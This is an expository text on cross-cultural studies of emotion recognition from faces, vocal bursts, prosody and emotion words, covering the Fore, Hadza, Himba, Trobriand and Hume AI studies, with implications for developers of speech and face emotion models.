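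For the second study, published in 1971, Ekman and Friesen sought out people with minimal exposure to literate cultures and gave them a different task. They told each participant a short story, showed a set of photographs and asked which face matched the story. Adults chose from three faces and children from two. In the sadness story, the person's child or mother has died. In the fear story, the person is alone in the house without a weapon while a wild pig stands in the doorway. Four of the six stories also named the emotion, as in "he is angry".

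Agreement was much higher this time. Depending on the other faces shown, adults chose the expected face 86% to 100% of the time for happiness, 82% to 87% for anger, 77% to 89% for disgust, 69% to 87% for sadness and 65% to 71% for surprise. For fear, the rate was 64% to 87% when the other faces did not include a surprised one, but 28% to 52% when they did. Guessing would have given 33%. Children chose the expected face at least 76% of the time for every story, but none of their fear trials included a surprised face.

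The choice of wrong answers therefore matters a great deal. Fore adults could tell a frightened face from an angry or sad one but had trouble telling it from a surprised one, even though the fear story was the most detailed of the six. The disgust stories were shown only with sad and surprised faces as alternatives, so nobody had to tell a disgusted face from an angry one. Many Fore had confused the two in 1969.

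There are also doubts about how the team collected the data. Sorenson later wrote that conversation between local translators and participants may have steered the answers towards what the experimenters expected, as Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues (2016) recount in *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*. The Fore were also less isolated than many retellings suggest, as they had sustained contact with Western settlers and missionaries (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020, *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*).

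These studies nevertheless changed the field and Ekman's own views. He had believed that people learn what facial expressions mean, and that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant captures the differences among emotions. In *An argument for basic emotions* (Ekman, 1992), he wrote that the findings forced him to reject both beliefs. The second is still in dispute, because researchers have used most later fieldwork to test how much of people's success at judging expressions comes from telling pleasant faces from unpleasant ones.

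### The in-group advantage

Agreement is high among people who live in cities and watch television. In 1987, Ekman and colleagues showed people in ten cultures photographs of white people's faces and asked them to choose one of seven emotion words for each. In every culture, a majority chose the expected word for each of the six emotions, but agreement on fear ranged from 65% in Japan to 91% in Estonia, and agreement on disgust from 60% in Japan to 89% in Italy.

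Elfenbein and Ambady (2002), in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, combined many such studies in a meta-analysis. People recognized emotions from other cultures better than chance, but they did better still when they shared a nation, ethnic group or region with the person they were judging. This "in-group advantage" was smaller between groups with more exposure to each other, measured by whether they lived in the same country, how near they were and how much they telephoned each other. Members of majority groups were worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them.

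An in-group advantage is hard to establish. If Japanese observers do worse than Americans with photographs of Americans, they may be unfamiliar with American faces, or they may find the words or the task harder. A balanced design, in which both groups judge both sets of faces, can separate these explanations. Suppose Americans score 85% on American faces and 75% on Japanese ones, while Japanese observers score 75% and 85%. Neither group is better overall and neither set of faces is easier, so the difference comes from whether the observer and the face are from the same culture. Critics of the meta-analysis argued that only studies that met requirements like these could support its conclusion.

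Elfenbein and her colleagues later proposed a dialect theory to explain the advantage, in which people everywhere have the same basic expressions but perform them with small local differences, like accents in a language. That would fit the culture-specific "accents" that researchers have found in posed faces. It would also explain the exposure result, since people get used to an accent by hearing it. However, a constructionist could explain that result by saying that people learn each other's emotion concepts through exposure, so the advantage doesn't favor either theory.

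### How the answer options shape the result

James Russell argued in 1994 that the evidence for universal recognition depended heavily on the methods researchers used to collect it. Most studies had used forced choice, in which the observer must pick from a short list of emotion words or faces. An observer who thinks a scowling man is concentrating may pick "anger" because it is the closest of the six emotions listed. The experimenter then counts this answer as agreement that the face shows anger, even though the observer saw concentration.

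Observers can also choose labels by elimination. A participant who has already used "happy", "sad" and "angry" for earlier photographs may give "disgusted" to a wrinkled nose because that word is left over. Gendron and colleagues note that forced choice can even make invented emotion categories look universal, both in industrialized countries and in a small-scale society.

A more basic problem is that observers can beat the guessing rate without recognizing any particular emotion. Crivelli and colleagues explain that someone who sees only that a face is unpleasant and highly activated can rule out "happy", "surprised" and "sad", leaving "afraid", "angry" and "disgusted". Choosing at random among those three gives 33% agreement, twice the guessing rate.

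Story prompts add another difficulty. A participant who hears that someone is looking at something unexpected may choose the wide-eyed face without thinking of surprise, because people open their eyes wide to see better.

Free labeling avoids these problems by asking observers to describe the face in their own words. When Charles Darwin let people choose their own words for photographs, their answers varied a lot. When he wrote to colleagues and missionaries abroad, he described the expression and named the emotion in the question, which left less room for variation. Izard, however, found that people in different cultures agreed about most emotions even when they chose their own words, a result that Ekman cites in reply to critics of forced choice.

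Free labeling also tests vocabulary and conversational habits. A person may understand a face but describe it in words that the researcher scores as wrong. So free labeling probably understates how much people in different cultures have in common, while forced choice overstates it.

### When a high hit rate misleads

A raw hit rate, such as the percentage of observers who call a scowl "anger", ignores how often they use the same word for other faces. Someone who calls every unpleasant face angry will be right about every scowl. To detect this, researchers use a confusion matrix, which has a row for each kind of face and a column for each answer. From it they can calculate the unbiased hit rate:

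unbiased hit rate = (correct answers)² ÷ (row total × column total)

This is the share of scowls that observers call anger, multiplied by the share of their "anger" answers that they give to scowls. It reaches 1 only if observers use "anger" for every scowl and for nothing else.

Gendron and colleagues' work with the Hadza of northern Tanzania shows why this matters. When the team visited in 2016, the participants were living in temporary camps and getting most of their food by hunting and gathering. The team asked 43 Hadza and 45 American adults to say in their own words what the person in each of six photographs was feeling. Converting the published proportions into counts and combining the five faces other than the scowl gives this matrix:

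| Group and face | "Anger" | Any other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza: scowl | 28 | 14 | 42 |
| Hadza: five other faces | 33 | 176 | 209 |
| Americans: scowl | 31 | 14 | 45 |
| Americans: five other faces | 1 | 224 | 225 |

The Hadza and the Americans matched scowls to "anger" at nearly the same rate, with raw hit rates of 67% and 69%. But the Hadza gave more than half of their "anger" answers to other faces, including 11 to the pout that Americans call sad. Their unbiased hit rate is 28² ÷ (42 × 61), or 0.31, while the Americans' is 31² ÷ (45 × 32), or 0.67. The Hadza figure is still well above the roughly 0.04 they would have scored by using the word regardless of the face.

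One explanation is that the Hadza language has few alternatives. The team counted only 21 terms in a Hadza dictionary that clearly referred to mental states, while English has hundreds for emotion alone. Another is that Hadza people make a variety of faces when angry, in which case their broader use of the word would be accurate. The matrix can't distinguish these explanations, but a developer who looked only at the results for scowls would miss the broader use of the word.

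Across all six faces, 73% of the American answers were the expected emotion word, compared with 24% of the Hadza answers. Only 7% of the Hadza called the gasping face afraid, and none called the face with the wrinkled nose disgusted. About half of all the Hadza answers described an action, compared with 6% of the American answers.

These answers may not be mistakes. Of the Hadza participants, 42% described the pouting face as crying, which a universalist could reasonably count as recognizing sadness. Gendron and colleagues reply that naming an action doesn't imply a belief about what caused it, and that participants also used "crying" for the wrinkled nose. Both arguments seem fair. The low score for sadness overstates how differently the Hadza see the face, but a system that returned only emotion words would still describe it in terms that many of them didn't naturally use.

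### Sorting faces in Namibia

A sorting task lets researchers wait until the end to ask participants for words. For *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (2014), Gendron, Roberson and colleagues gave 36 photographs to Himba herders in remote villages of northwestern Namibia and to visitors at the Boston Museum of Science. The final samples had 54 Himba and 67 Americans. The photographs showed six people, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. The researchers asked participants to sort the photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion.

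Half the participants sorted freely. The other half heard the six emotion words in their own language before they started and again as they worked. If people everywhere see the same six categories, the Americans and the Himba should have made roughly the same six piles even without hearing the words. The Americans came close to this when sorting freely, but the Himba didn't. Hearing the words brought both cultures' piles closer to the six categories, although the Himba piles still differed substantially from the American ones.

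When asked what was in their piles, Americans used an average of 4.45 specific emotion words, compared with 0.81 for the Himba, who more often named actions such as laughing or looking.

The effect of the words can be explained in two ways. Constructionists think the words brought emotion concepts to mind, and that people need those concepts to see a face as angry or afraid. A basic emotion theorist could answer that the Himba only learned from the words how the researchers wanted the faces sorted. This second explanation is believable, particularly because some participants at first sorted the photographs by who was in them. But if it were right, we would expect the Himba to match the Americans once they had heard the words, and they didn't.

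### The "fear" face in the Trobriand Islands

Crivelli and colleagues used a task that required only pointing. They showed each of 68 children and teenagers in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea six photographs and asked them to touch the face of the person who felt a given emotion. Each participant heard only one emotion word, so they could not answer by elimination. Two of the researchers had learned the local language and lived on the islands for months. The team gave the same test to 113 children in Madrid.

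The Spanish children chose the expected face 93% of the time and the Trobrianders 32%, when guessing would have given 17%. The Trobrianders matched happiness to the smiling face 58% of the time, and chose the expected face 46% of the time for sadness, 31% for fear, 25% for disgust and 7% for anger. In a second study, 36 children on Matemo Island in Mozambique chose the expected face 56% of the time for happiness and between 22% and 53% for the other emotions. Video clips produced much the same results as photographs.

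When asked to pick out the angry person, Trobrianders chose the gasping, wide-eyed "fear" face 30% of the time, four times as often as the scowl. Only 15 participants heard the word for anger, and each chose twice, so the percentages for individual emotions are rough.

But fieldwork gives some reason to believe the finding. *A Multidisciplinary Approach to Research in Small-Scale Societies* (Crivelli, Jarillo and Fridlund, 2016) reports that Trobrianders associate wide-open eyes with anger or with supernatural beings. To frighten children, adults imitate the wide-eyed face of an evil spirit. Local carvings of flying witches have big glowing eyes and gaping mouths. In a foundation myth, a dead woman returns to care for her grandchild, and her huge eyes frighten her son-in-law when he sees them in a dark corner of the house.

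A Trobriander who makes this face is therefore threatening someone, which fits Fridlund's view of faces as signals meant to influence others. A system that labeled the face "afraid" would suggest that the person making it needed reassurance, but a Trobriand observer would see a reason to back away.

### How much valence explains

These results leave open how much people in different cultures recognize beyond pleasant and unpleasant. Gendron and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 54 Hadza and 48 American adults. Participants heard a short story that included an emotion word and chose between two faces. The faces differed in valence, in arousal, in both or in neither. For example, a smile and a scowl differ in valence, while a scowl and a gasp differ in neither because both are unpleasant and highly activated. The table shows the estimated probability of choosing the expected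 face, which would be 50% by guessing.

| What distinguished the two faces | Hadza | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Valence and arousal | 80% | 90% |
| Valence only | 77% | 87% |
| Arousal only | 62% | 83% |
| Neither | 64% | 87% |

A standard correction for guessing subtracts the score expected from guessing, then divides by the difference between a perfect score and that guessing score. For the Hadza, it turns 80% into 61% and 64% into 28%, so they lost more than half of their success when they couldn't use valence and arousal. The Americans lost less than a tenth of theirs. By this estimate, valence and arousal explain most, but not all, of the Hadza's success beyond guessing.

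Most of the remaining success came from the fear story, for which the Hadza chose the gasping face 72% of the time. The rates for anger and disgust were 61% and 59%, and the disgust result was not reliably above chance. Among Hadza with no schooling and little Swahili, only fear remained above chance, at 65%. Gendron and colleagues discount the fear result because almost nobody called the same kind of face "afraid" in free labeling, and because it didn't appear in studies of other small-scale societies. They seem a little too quick to discount it, since the task with two faces was designed to detect knowledge that free labeling might miss and did detect some. But the effect is too small to be much use in judging an individual face.

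Crivelli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by analyzing the Trobrianders' whole pattern of choices. About 67% of the association between words and faces lay along a dimension that the researchers interpreted as valence, and another 30% along one they interpreted as arousal. But happiness was the only pleasant emotion in the test, so if the children had recognized happiness specifically, they would have appeared to be recognizing valence.

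Russell uses the term "minimal universality" for the view that people everywhere can read valence and arousal but not necessarily specific emotions. Even that view may need qualifying. Lorette (2021), in *Investigating Emotion Perception via the Two-Dimensional Affect and Feeling Space*, had Chinese and non-Chinese participants rate a Mandarin speaker's feelings on continuous scales of pleasantness and activation, and found that the two groups' ratings varied. Lorette also describes a study in which people in Northern Ireland, Serbia, Peru and Guatemala agreed about whether a recorded person felt good or bad but differed slightly about how good or bad. Earlier researchers mostly inferred agreement from how people matched words or sorted faces, which would hide such small differences.

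### What observers expect an expression to look like

Nearly all these studies began with faces that Western researchers had chosen. In their Hadza study, for instance, Gendron and colleagues used only photographs that at least 75% of American raters had labeled with the intended emotion, which gave the American participants an advantage. In 2012, Rachael Jack and colleagues found a way to let the observers supply the expressions.

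A computer generated a face and made it move at random for 1.25 seconds, combining movements from 42 action units. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* gives an example in which the outer brows rise, the corners of the lips pull up and the lips part. An observer assigned each animation to one of the six basic emotions. Over many trials, the researchers could use this method, called reverse correlation, to work out which movements made a particular observer say "anger", and so model the angry face that person expected to see.

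*Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* describes a study of 15 European and 15 Chinese observers. The Europeans' models used a distinct set of muscle movements for each of the six emotions. The Chinese observers' models were less consistent with one another and overlapped between emotions. The European models also relied more on the mouth and lower face, while the Chinese models relied more on the eyes and upper face.

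These differences can't come from a biased choice of photographs, since the movements were random. They might help explain why East Asian participants often score lower than Westerners on standard photographs of fear, surprise, anger and disgust, a pattern that *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* describes. If the photographs match European expectations better than Chinese ones, Chinese observers will seem worse at recognizing emotion.

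However, the experiment had only 30 observers and still forced them to choose among six categories. The Chinese models may have overlapped because Chinese observers would divide facial expressions into different categories. Jack's group later modeled more than 60 emotions in Western European and East Asian observers, and those results didn't support six universal expressions either.

Observers who choose the same word can also disagree about how strong the emotion is. Engelmann and Pogosyan (2013), in *Emotion perception across cultures*, review evidence that Americans tend to rate the same face as more intense than Japanese observers do. David Matsumoto suspected that the usual question about intensity was ambiguous, so he asked separately how strong the display was and how strongly the person felt. Americans rated the display higher than Japanese observers did, but the feeling lower.

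In a follow-up with altered photographs, Americans rated the display as stronger than the feeling when expressions were intense. Japanese observers rated the feeling as stronger than the display when expressions were faint. Each group seems to allow for its own display rules, with people used to exaggerated smiles discounting them and people used to restraint assuming that a slight smile conceals more. A system that measures happiness by the size of a smile makes neither adjustment.

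Japanese observers also pay more attention to the other people in a scene. In one study that Engelmann and Pogosyan describe, Japanese participants considered the surrounding people when judging how someone felt, while Americans considered only that person. Face-reading software usually crops out everything but the face, so it discards information that Japanese observers would use.

### The universalist replies

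Despite all this, a large majority of emotion researchers in a 2014 survey, cited by Crivelli and colleagues, agreed that certain facial expressions signal the same emotions to everyone. In *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023) dismiss universal facial expressions as one of the "zombie ideas" that survive more by inertia than merit.

Universalists reply that studies keep finding above-chance recognition, even in remote places. Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins tested people in Burkina Faso and found 47.5% agreement overall, when guessing would have given 12.5%. Agreement was 84% for happiness, 33% for anger and 30% for fear. Gendron and colleagues counted 11 experiments in small-scale societies since 2008. Four supported universality, and three of those four used forced choice. Tracy told Suttie (2017) that the large number of studies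 with similar results shows that something about emotional expression is universal.

The evidence, including the Hadza and Trobriand results, supports the claim that facial expressions carry information across cultures. That claim is much weaker than saying people everywhere see anger in a scowl. Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner suggested that recognition rates should reach 70% to 90% to support universality. In the field studies since 2008 that report recognition rates, the rates for emotions other than happiness fall well short of that range.

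Tracy also argues that open-ended questions are too hard for children and for people in small-scale societies, so researchers need stories and other aids to test what they know. Task difficulty probably explains part of the gap. Even when valence and arousal could both help participants choose, the Hadza picked the expected face 80% of the time, compared with 90% for Americans. But unfamiliarity with experiments can't easily explain why the same Hadza participants, doing the same task, dropped to 64% when neither could help.

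Poor translation could also make people seem worse at recognizing emotions than they are. Ekman found no word for disgust in the Fore language, and Crivelli and colleagues left surprise out of their study because they found no single word for it in the Trobriand language. A missing word could easily lower scores in free labeling. Poor translation is less likely to explain why Trobrianders chose the gasping face for anger, since the researchers had checked the local word for anger through interviews and earlier ethnographic work.

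The most ambitious reply is *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024). Several of the researchers work at Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software. The team wanted to avoid three weaknesses of earlier work: reliance on a few stereotyped photographs, reliance on translated words, and the risk that observers were responding to a person's age, sex or surroundings instead of the expression.

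The researchers began with 4,659 varied images of faces. They asked 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela to copy the expressions in front of a webcam, which produced 423,193 photographs. While copying each face, participants judged what the person in the original image was feeling by choosing from 48 emotions and mental states, and rated the intensity of each one they chose from 0 to 100. They answered in Chinese in China, Amharic in Ethiopia, Spanish in Venezuela and English in the other three countries. Another 7,957 people rated photographs of participants from their own country.

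The team then trained a neural network to predict, from a copied expression, the average ratings that people in each country had given the original. Because people were randomly assigned the faces they copied, the network couldn't succeed by learning, for example, that older women look sad. It also had no information about which words were translations of each other. If Venezuelans had used *alegría* for the faces that Americans called sad, the network would have learned that pairing.

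The researchers finally tested the network on the original images, which it hadn't seen in training, and looked for patterns in its predictions that matched people's ratings. They found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning, 21 of which showed strong evidence of universality. For 12 of these, including anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness, the closest translations were associated with the same facial movements in all six countries. For another four, the words differed slightly. For example, faces that people in some countries associated with contemplation suggested doubt to people in others.

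This is much better evidence for shared categories than the early studies provided. Anger, disgust and fear came out as separate dimensions although all three are unpleasant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cultures share only valence and arousal. The method also improves on the six-million-video study, whose network learned its labels only from English speakers.

But a shared dimension doesn't mean people agree about a particular face. For each image, the network predicted the average judgement of about 15 people per country, and averaging removes the disagreements between individuals. If a third of Ethiopians and two thirds of Americans saw anger in a scowl, and both groups saw it less in other faces, anger could still emerge as a shared dimension. Participants also chose from a fixed list of words, although 48 options make it much harder to answer by elimination than six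 would. Brooks and colleagues say they were studying what expressions convey to observers, not whether expressions reveal what someone feels.

The network makes a separate prediction for each country, so it isn't culture-blind. A developer could use it to report how most people in China would see a face and how most people in Venezuela would. For the 21 shared dimensions, the two reports would often be similar. It is less clear that they would resemble the judgements of someone in a Hadza camp or a Trobriand village, because everyone in the mimicry task had a computer and a webcam, and probably years of exposure to the same films, advertisements and emojis.

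## Emotion in the voice across cultures and in speech models

People can often hear over the phone that a friend is upset. But listeners in Namibia and Boston may not hear the same emotion in a scream, and a speech model learns the judgments of the listeners who labeled its training recordings.

Researchers study two kinds of vocal signal. Vocalizations, also called vocal bursts, are short wordless sounds such as laughs, screams and sighs. Prosody is the tone of voice in which someone speaks. A sad person might sob, or might say "I don't know what to do" in a sad voice. Pell, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Speak or shout?* that these are quite different instances of sadness. When people speak, having to pronounce words limits how much their voices can change.

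A speech model works from measurements of the sound wave. *Emotion in Nonverbal Communication* describes three of them: fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch; energy, which they hear as loudness; and the spectrum, the spread of energy across low and high frequencies, which they hear as voice quality. Models also use timing, such as speaking speed and pause length. Older systems typically measured these features in short slices and summarized them over a whole utterance, for example as average pitch. Newer neural networks usually learn their own features from the recording. No single measurement is enough to identify an emotion, since an angry shout and a triumphant cheer can both be loud and high-pitched.

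### The Himba experiments

Sauter, Eisner and colleagues (2009), in *Universal vocal signals of emotion*, played English speakers' vocalizations to 29 Himba from northern Namibia and 25 British adults. Each participant heard a short story, such as one about someone whose relative has died. The experimenters asked how the person felt, replayed the story if necessary, and then played two sounds. The participant pointed to the one they thought the person would make. Everyone did this four times for each of nine emotions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, calculated from the published test statistics. Guessing would have given 50%.

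| Sound and intended emotion | British | Himba |
|---|---|---|
| Laugh (amusement) | 97 | 83 |
| Retch (disgust) | 99 | 74 |
| Sharp breath (surprise) | 92 | 73 |
| Scream (fear) | 99 | 70 |
| Sob (sadness) | 95 | 65 |
| Growl (anger) | 95 | 64 |
| Cheer (achievement) | 99 | not above chance |
| Sigh (relief) | 91 | not above chance |
| Moan (sensual pleasure) | 86 | not above chance |

As with faces, the choice of wrong answers affects how to interpret the scores. For each emotion, two of the four wrong sounds had the same valence as the right one and two had the opposite valence. A listener who could only tell pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones would get two trials right and guess on the other two, scoring 75% on average. The Himba exceeded that only for laughter. But they fell short of it for cheers, sighs and moans, so valence alone doesn't explain the pattern either.

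The team published the full study in 2010 as *Cross-cultural recognition of basic emotions through nonverbal emotional vocalizations*. It added vocalizations by Himba speakers and found that each group recognized the other's sounds for the basic emotions. According to *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, the British listeners matched Himba sounds to the stories for all nine emotions, while the Himba matched their own group's sounds for every emotion except relief. The British result is hard for constructionists to explain, because few people in Britain have heard Himba vocalizations.

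Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) visited the Himba again for *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*. They first left out the stories and asked 24 Himba and 24 visitors to the Boston Museum of Science to name the emotion in each sound in their own words. The Himba called laughter amused or happy 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the Americans. The Himba also called some screams fearful, but they used the word for so many other sounds that the result was no better than chance. For the other seven kinds of sound, the Himba gave the expected emotion less than 5% of the time.

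As with faces, the Himba often named an action first, such as screaming, and the experimenters then prompted them for a feeling word. Their answers matched the valence of the sound 50% of the time and its arousal 37% of the time, compared with 75% and 73% for the Americans. The low figure for arousal is surprising because pitch and loudness usually track arousal in spontaneous speech. Gendron and colleagues suggest that their posed sounds may not have followed this pattern.

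A second experiment used the stories and the two-sound choice again with 37 Himba, but varied whether the two sounds differed in valence, arousal, both or neither. The Himba did reliably better than chance only when the sounds differed in valence alone, and even then they were right just 61% of the time.

This is weak evidence that the Himba heard valence. They did no better than guessing when the sounds differed in both valence and arousal, even though that should have been at least as easy. Over the whole task they were right about half the time, whereas *Novel vocalizations are understood across cultures* reports 62.5% accuracy for Sauter's Himba participants hearing English sounds. The free-labeling experiment is better evidence for valence. The Himba mostly failed at the task in the second experiment, and the two teams disagree about why.

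### The argument over the comprehension check

Sauter's team had required participants to explain the emotion in each story in their own words before hearing any of its sounds, and had then given all the trials for that story in a row. Gendron's team asked participants only whether they had understood, accepted a yes or no, and mixed trials from different stories together.

In a 2015 commentary, Sauter's team argued that the missing check could explain why Gendron's team had failed to replicate the original result. Sauter's team also objected that Gendron's team had included triumph, pleasure and relief, which could have hidden success on the basic emotions. Sauter's team reanalyzed its own data and reported that the Himba had recognized emotions whether or not the wrong sound had the same valence as the right one.

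Gendron (2015), replying with Debi Roberson and Barrett, found the same pattern after removing the positive emotions. They also argued that the comprehension check may have taught participants the category the experiment was supposed to test for, since they had to keep listening until they could explain a story in the expected way. Barrett and Gendron (2016), in *The Importance of Context*, add that giving the trials in a row made learning easier. Someone who hears a cry and a laugh, then a cry and a different sound, can work out that the cry is the right answer because it is repeated.

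Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues (2019) provide some support for this objection. They invented sounds for emotion categories that are not supposed to be universal, and Hadza, Chinese and American participants still matched them better than chance. However, Sauter's participants also had to explain the stories about relief and achievement, and completed those trials in a row. If the procedure taught them the categories, it is unclear why they learned only those that basic emotion theory predicts.

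Another explanation is that people are good at guessing what a sound depicts. *Novel vocalizations are understood across cultures* found that people could understand newly invented sounds, whose meanings weren't limited to emotions, about as well as they recognize emotional vocalizations from other cultures. In Sauter's disgust story, someone has just eaten rotten food, and a listener could match that story to retching without having a concept of disgust. Experimenters could reduce these problems by asking participants what happened in each story instead of how the person felt, mixing the trials, and choosing stories that don't suggest a particular sound.

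### Ten countries and a village in Bhutan

Cordaro, Keltner and colleagues (2016) used the story method to test 17 vocal bursts on 453 listeners in ten countries and on people in a remote village in Bhutan. All the wrong sounds had the same valence as the right one, so listeners couldn't pick the right one by valence alone. They could also answer "none of the above". Judging by the published effect sizes, guessing would have produced about 25% correct answers.

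*Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the results. For positive emotions, average accuracy ranged from 64% in South Korea to 87.5% in New Zealand, where only 11 people took part. For negative emotions, it ranged from 71% in India to 89% in Poland. Accuracy was above chance for all but three of the 170 combinations of emotion and country: sympathy and desire for food in South Korea, and surprise in India. The Bhutanese villagers scored above chance for all 17 sounds, although only barely for relief.

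Barrett and Gendron's published criticism mostly concerns how Cordaro's team described earlier research. For instance, they object that the team's paper counted their Himba study as evidence for universality. They also repeat that stories supply listeners with emotion concepts, but concede that the "none of the above" option may have reduced the problem. The Bhutanese results are therefore fairly good evidence that people in a remote community can hear more than valence, at least when they are given a story that indicates which emotion to listen for. The results don't show what the villagers would have called the sounds without a story.

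### Differences between speakers and listeners

*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 37 studies of vocalizations and prosody, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognized a wide variety of emotions in speakers from other cultures with better-than-chance accuracy, but were more accurate with speakers from their own. If every test had offered two choices, accuracy across cultures would have ranged from about 67% to 89%, depending on the emotion.

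Accuracy was lower and the in-group advantage was larger when the two cultures were further apart. Laukka and Elfenbein measured this distance with Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which score countries on traits such as individualism. The gradual decline in accuracy fits the dialect theory that Elfenbein and her colleagues proposed.

These findings concern how people interpret voices. *Vocal communication across cultures* notes that hardly anyone has closely examined how the sounds people produce differ between cultures. It also suggests that deliberate sounds may be harder to identify across distant cultures than spontaneous ones. Most experimenters have used deliberate sounds, so they may have underestimated how well people from distant cultures understand each other's spontaneous laughs and screams. Their experiments also don't show how often people growl when they are angry.

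### Vocal bursts in five countries

The Hume AI team that modeled judgements of faces in six countries had earlier used the same method with voices. In *Hume AI Publication in Nature Human Behavior*, Brooks (2023) describes how 8,941 people in China, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela judged and imitated vocal bursts, producing 282,906 recordings. Another 7,879 people judged the imitations. The researchers then trained a neural network on the imitations and tested it on the original sounds.

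The network distinguished 24 kinds of vocal expression, 21 of which had the same primary meaning in all five countries. The other three did in four countries. Brooks reports that the meanings were 79% preserved across cultures. Like the 70% figure from the six million videos, the 79% measures similarity between countries, not a model's accuracy.

Relief and triumph were among the shared meanings, although the Himba in Sauter's study had not recognized English speakers' sighs of relief or cheers of triumph. As with faces, exposure to the same films may have helped, but it can't fully explain this if the Bhutanese villagers, who had much less exposure, also recognized triumph.

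Some of the 24 kinds also combined several emotions. One was "anger/distress", which would be of little use to a call center that wants to handle angry customers differently from distressed ones.

### Tone of voice in a foreign language

Speech models often have to infer emotion from conversation, where prosody matters more than screams or sobs. Listeners can recognize some emotions in foreign prosody. In one study described in *The expression of awe*, people in India and the United States reliably identified 12 emotions in short speech samples from five countries. But many studies have found that listeners do better in their native language, according to *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*.

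Pell and colleagues compared prosody with vocalizations directly. They recruited 25 native speakers of Mandarin and 25 of Arabic, all living in Montreal and fluent in English. The speech recordings used nonsense sentences (pseudo-utterances) that follow the sound patterns of Mandarin, Arabic or English, so listeners had to rely on tone of voice. Participants heard the first 200 milliseconds of each recording, then progressively longer portions.

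Listeners settled on an emotion after an average of 417 milliseconds for vocalizations and 765 milliseconds for prosody in their native language, and they were more accurate with vocalizations. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers chose the recordings. In earlier tests, listeners had recognized every selected vocalization at more than five times the chance rate, while the minimum for speech was three times the chance rate.

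The Chinese listeners recognized emotions better in Mandarin than in the other languages, but the Arab listeners had no such advantage in Arabic. The quality of the recordings may partly explain the difference. In earlier tests of the selected speech, native listeners' average recognition rates for the different emotions ranged from 64% to 82% in Mandarin and from 55% to 74% in Arabic.

### Testing speech models in a new language

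Speech emotion models usually lose accuracy when developers train them in one language and test them in another. The reason lies in how they learn. As Shou, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning*, explain, training means finding the parameters θ that minimize

average over the dataset of L(F(X; θ), Y)

Here X is a recording, Y is its emotion label, F(X; θ) is the model's output, and L is the penalty for a wrong label. The average includes only the training recordings. A new language can change X, because the speech sounds different. It can also change Y, because local listeners may label the same voice differently. Researchers call this second change "concept shift".

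The first problem could arise with Mandarin, whose speakers use pitch to distinguish words. A model trained on English might mistake ordinary changes in pitch for signs of emotion. Recordings can also differ for reasons unrelated to language, such as a different microphone, a noisy phone line, or actors who exaggerate more. If a model did worse on Pell's Arabic recordings than on the Mandarin ones, it might simply be because the Arabic recordings were less clear, since even native listeners found them harder.

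Developers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model trained on English recordings from one studio scores 75% on new English recordings from that studio, 65% on English recordings from a second studio, and 50% on Mandarin recordings from the second studio. The first drop, of 10 points, happened without a change of language. The further drop of 15 points could come from unfamiliar speech sounds, different emotional meanings, or both.

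The developers could then train the model further on unlabeled Mandarin speech, which would help it adjust to the sound of Mandarin without labels linking voices to emotions. If its score rose to 60%, unfamiliar sounds would probably account for at least 10 of the 15 points, leaving at most five for differences in meaning.

Asking Mandarin and English speakers to label the same recordings would test for differences in meaning more directly. Laughs, sobs and growls would give a cleaner comparison than speech, because English speakers who don't know Mandarin would also be unfamiliar with its sounds. If the two groups still disagreed, the developers would need labels from local listeners, since better microphones or more unlabeled audio wouldn't fix the problem.

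Multimodal models, language models that also take audio, images or video, make these tests harder to interpret. Shou and colleagues describe how an encoder turns a recording into numbers and a connector converts those numbers into a form the language model can process alongside words. Some of these models can identify emotions without training on labeled emotion data, and can outperform older systems that needed a lot of it. Developers still need local labels to check the results.

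A multimodal model that knows Mandarin could label a customer's complaint "angry" from the words alone, even if it had learned nothing about how angry Mandarin speakers sound. A high score on ordinary speech would therefore be weak evidence that it can interpret tone of voice across cultures. Developers could test this with nonsense sentences like those Pell and colleagues used. If the model does well on ordinary Mandarin but poorly on nonsense sentences whose emotion native listeners can recognize, it is probably relying on the words.

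## Emotion words: whether the labels mean the same thing in different languages

Emotion inference systems usually return a word, whether they analyze faces, voices or text. A company that sells the same system in London and Madrid will probably translate only the list of words, so a face labeled "angry" in London becomes *enfadado* in Madrid. If the two words don't cover the same emotional states, users in the two cities will draw different conclusions from the same output.

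### Words without exact equivalents

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has long argued that emotion words seldom match across languages. In *"Sadness" and "anger" in Russian* (1998), she points out that English *sad* and *angry* have no exact equivalents in Russian, and that Russian *grust'*, *pečal'* and *serdit'sja* have none in English. On this argument, English-speaking psychologists who call sadness or anger a universal human emotion have mistaken the categories of English for categories of human nature. The Ilongot of the Philippines have a concept, *liget*, that overlaps with anger but also includes energy and passion. An Ilongot psychologist could list *liget* as a basic emotion and ask whether English speakers have it.

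Languages also differ in how many emotion words they have. *The meaning of 'frustration' across languages* (Soriano and Ogarkova, 2025) cites catalogs of roughly 400 to 2,000 emotion words for languages such as English, Dutch and Chinese, but only dozens for Palauan and for Dalabon, an Australian language. Some words have no one-word translation elsewhere, such as German *Sehnsucht*, Portuguese *saudade* and Japanese *amae*.

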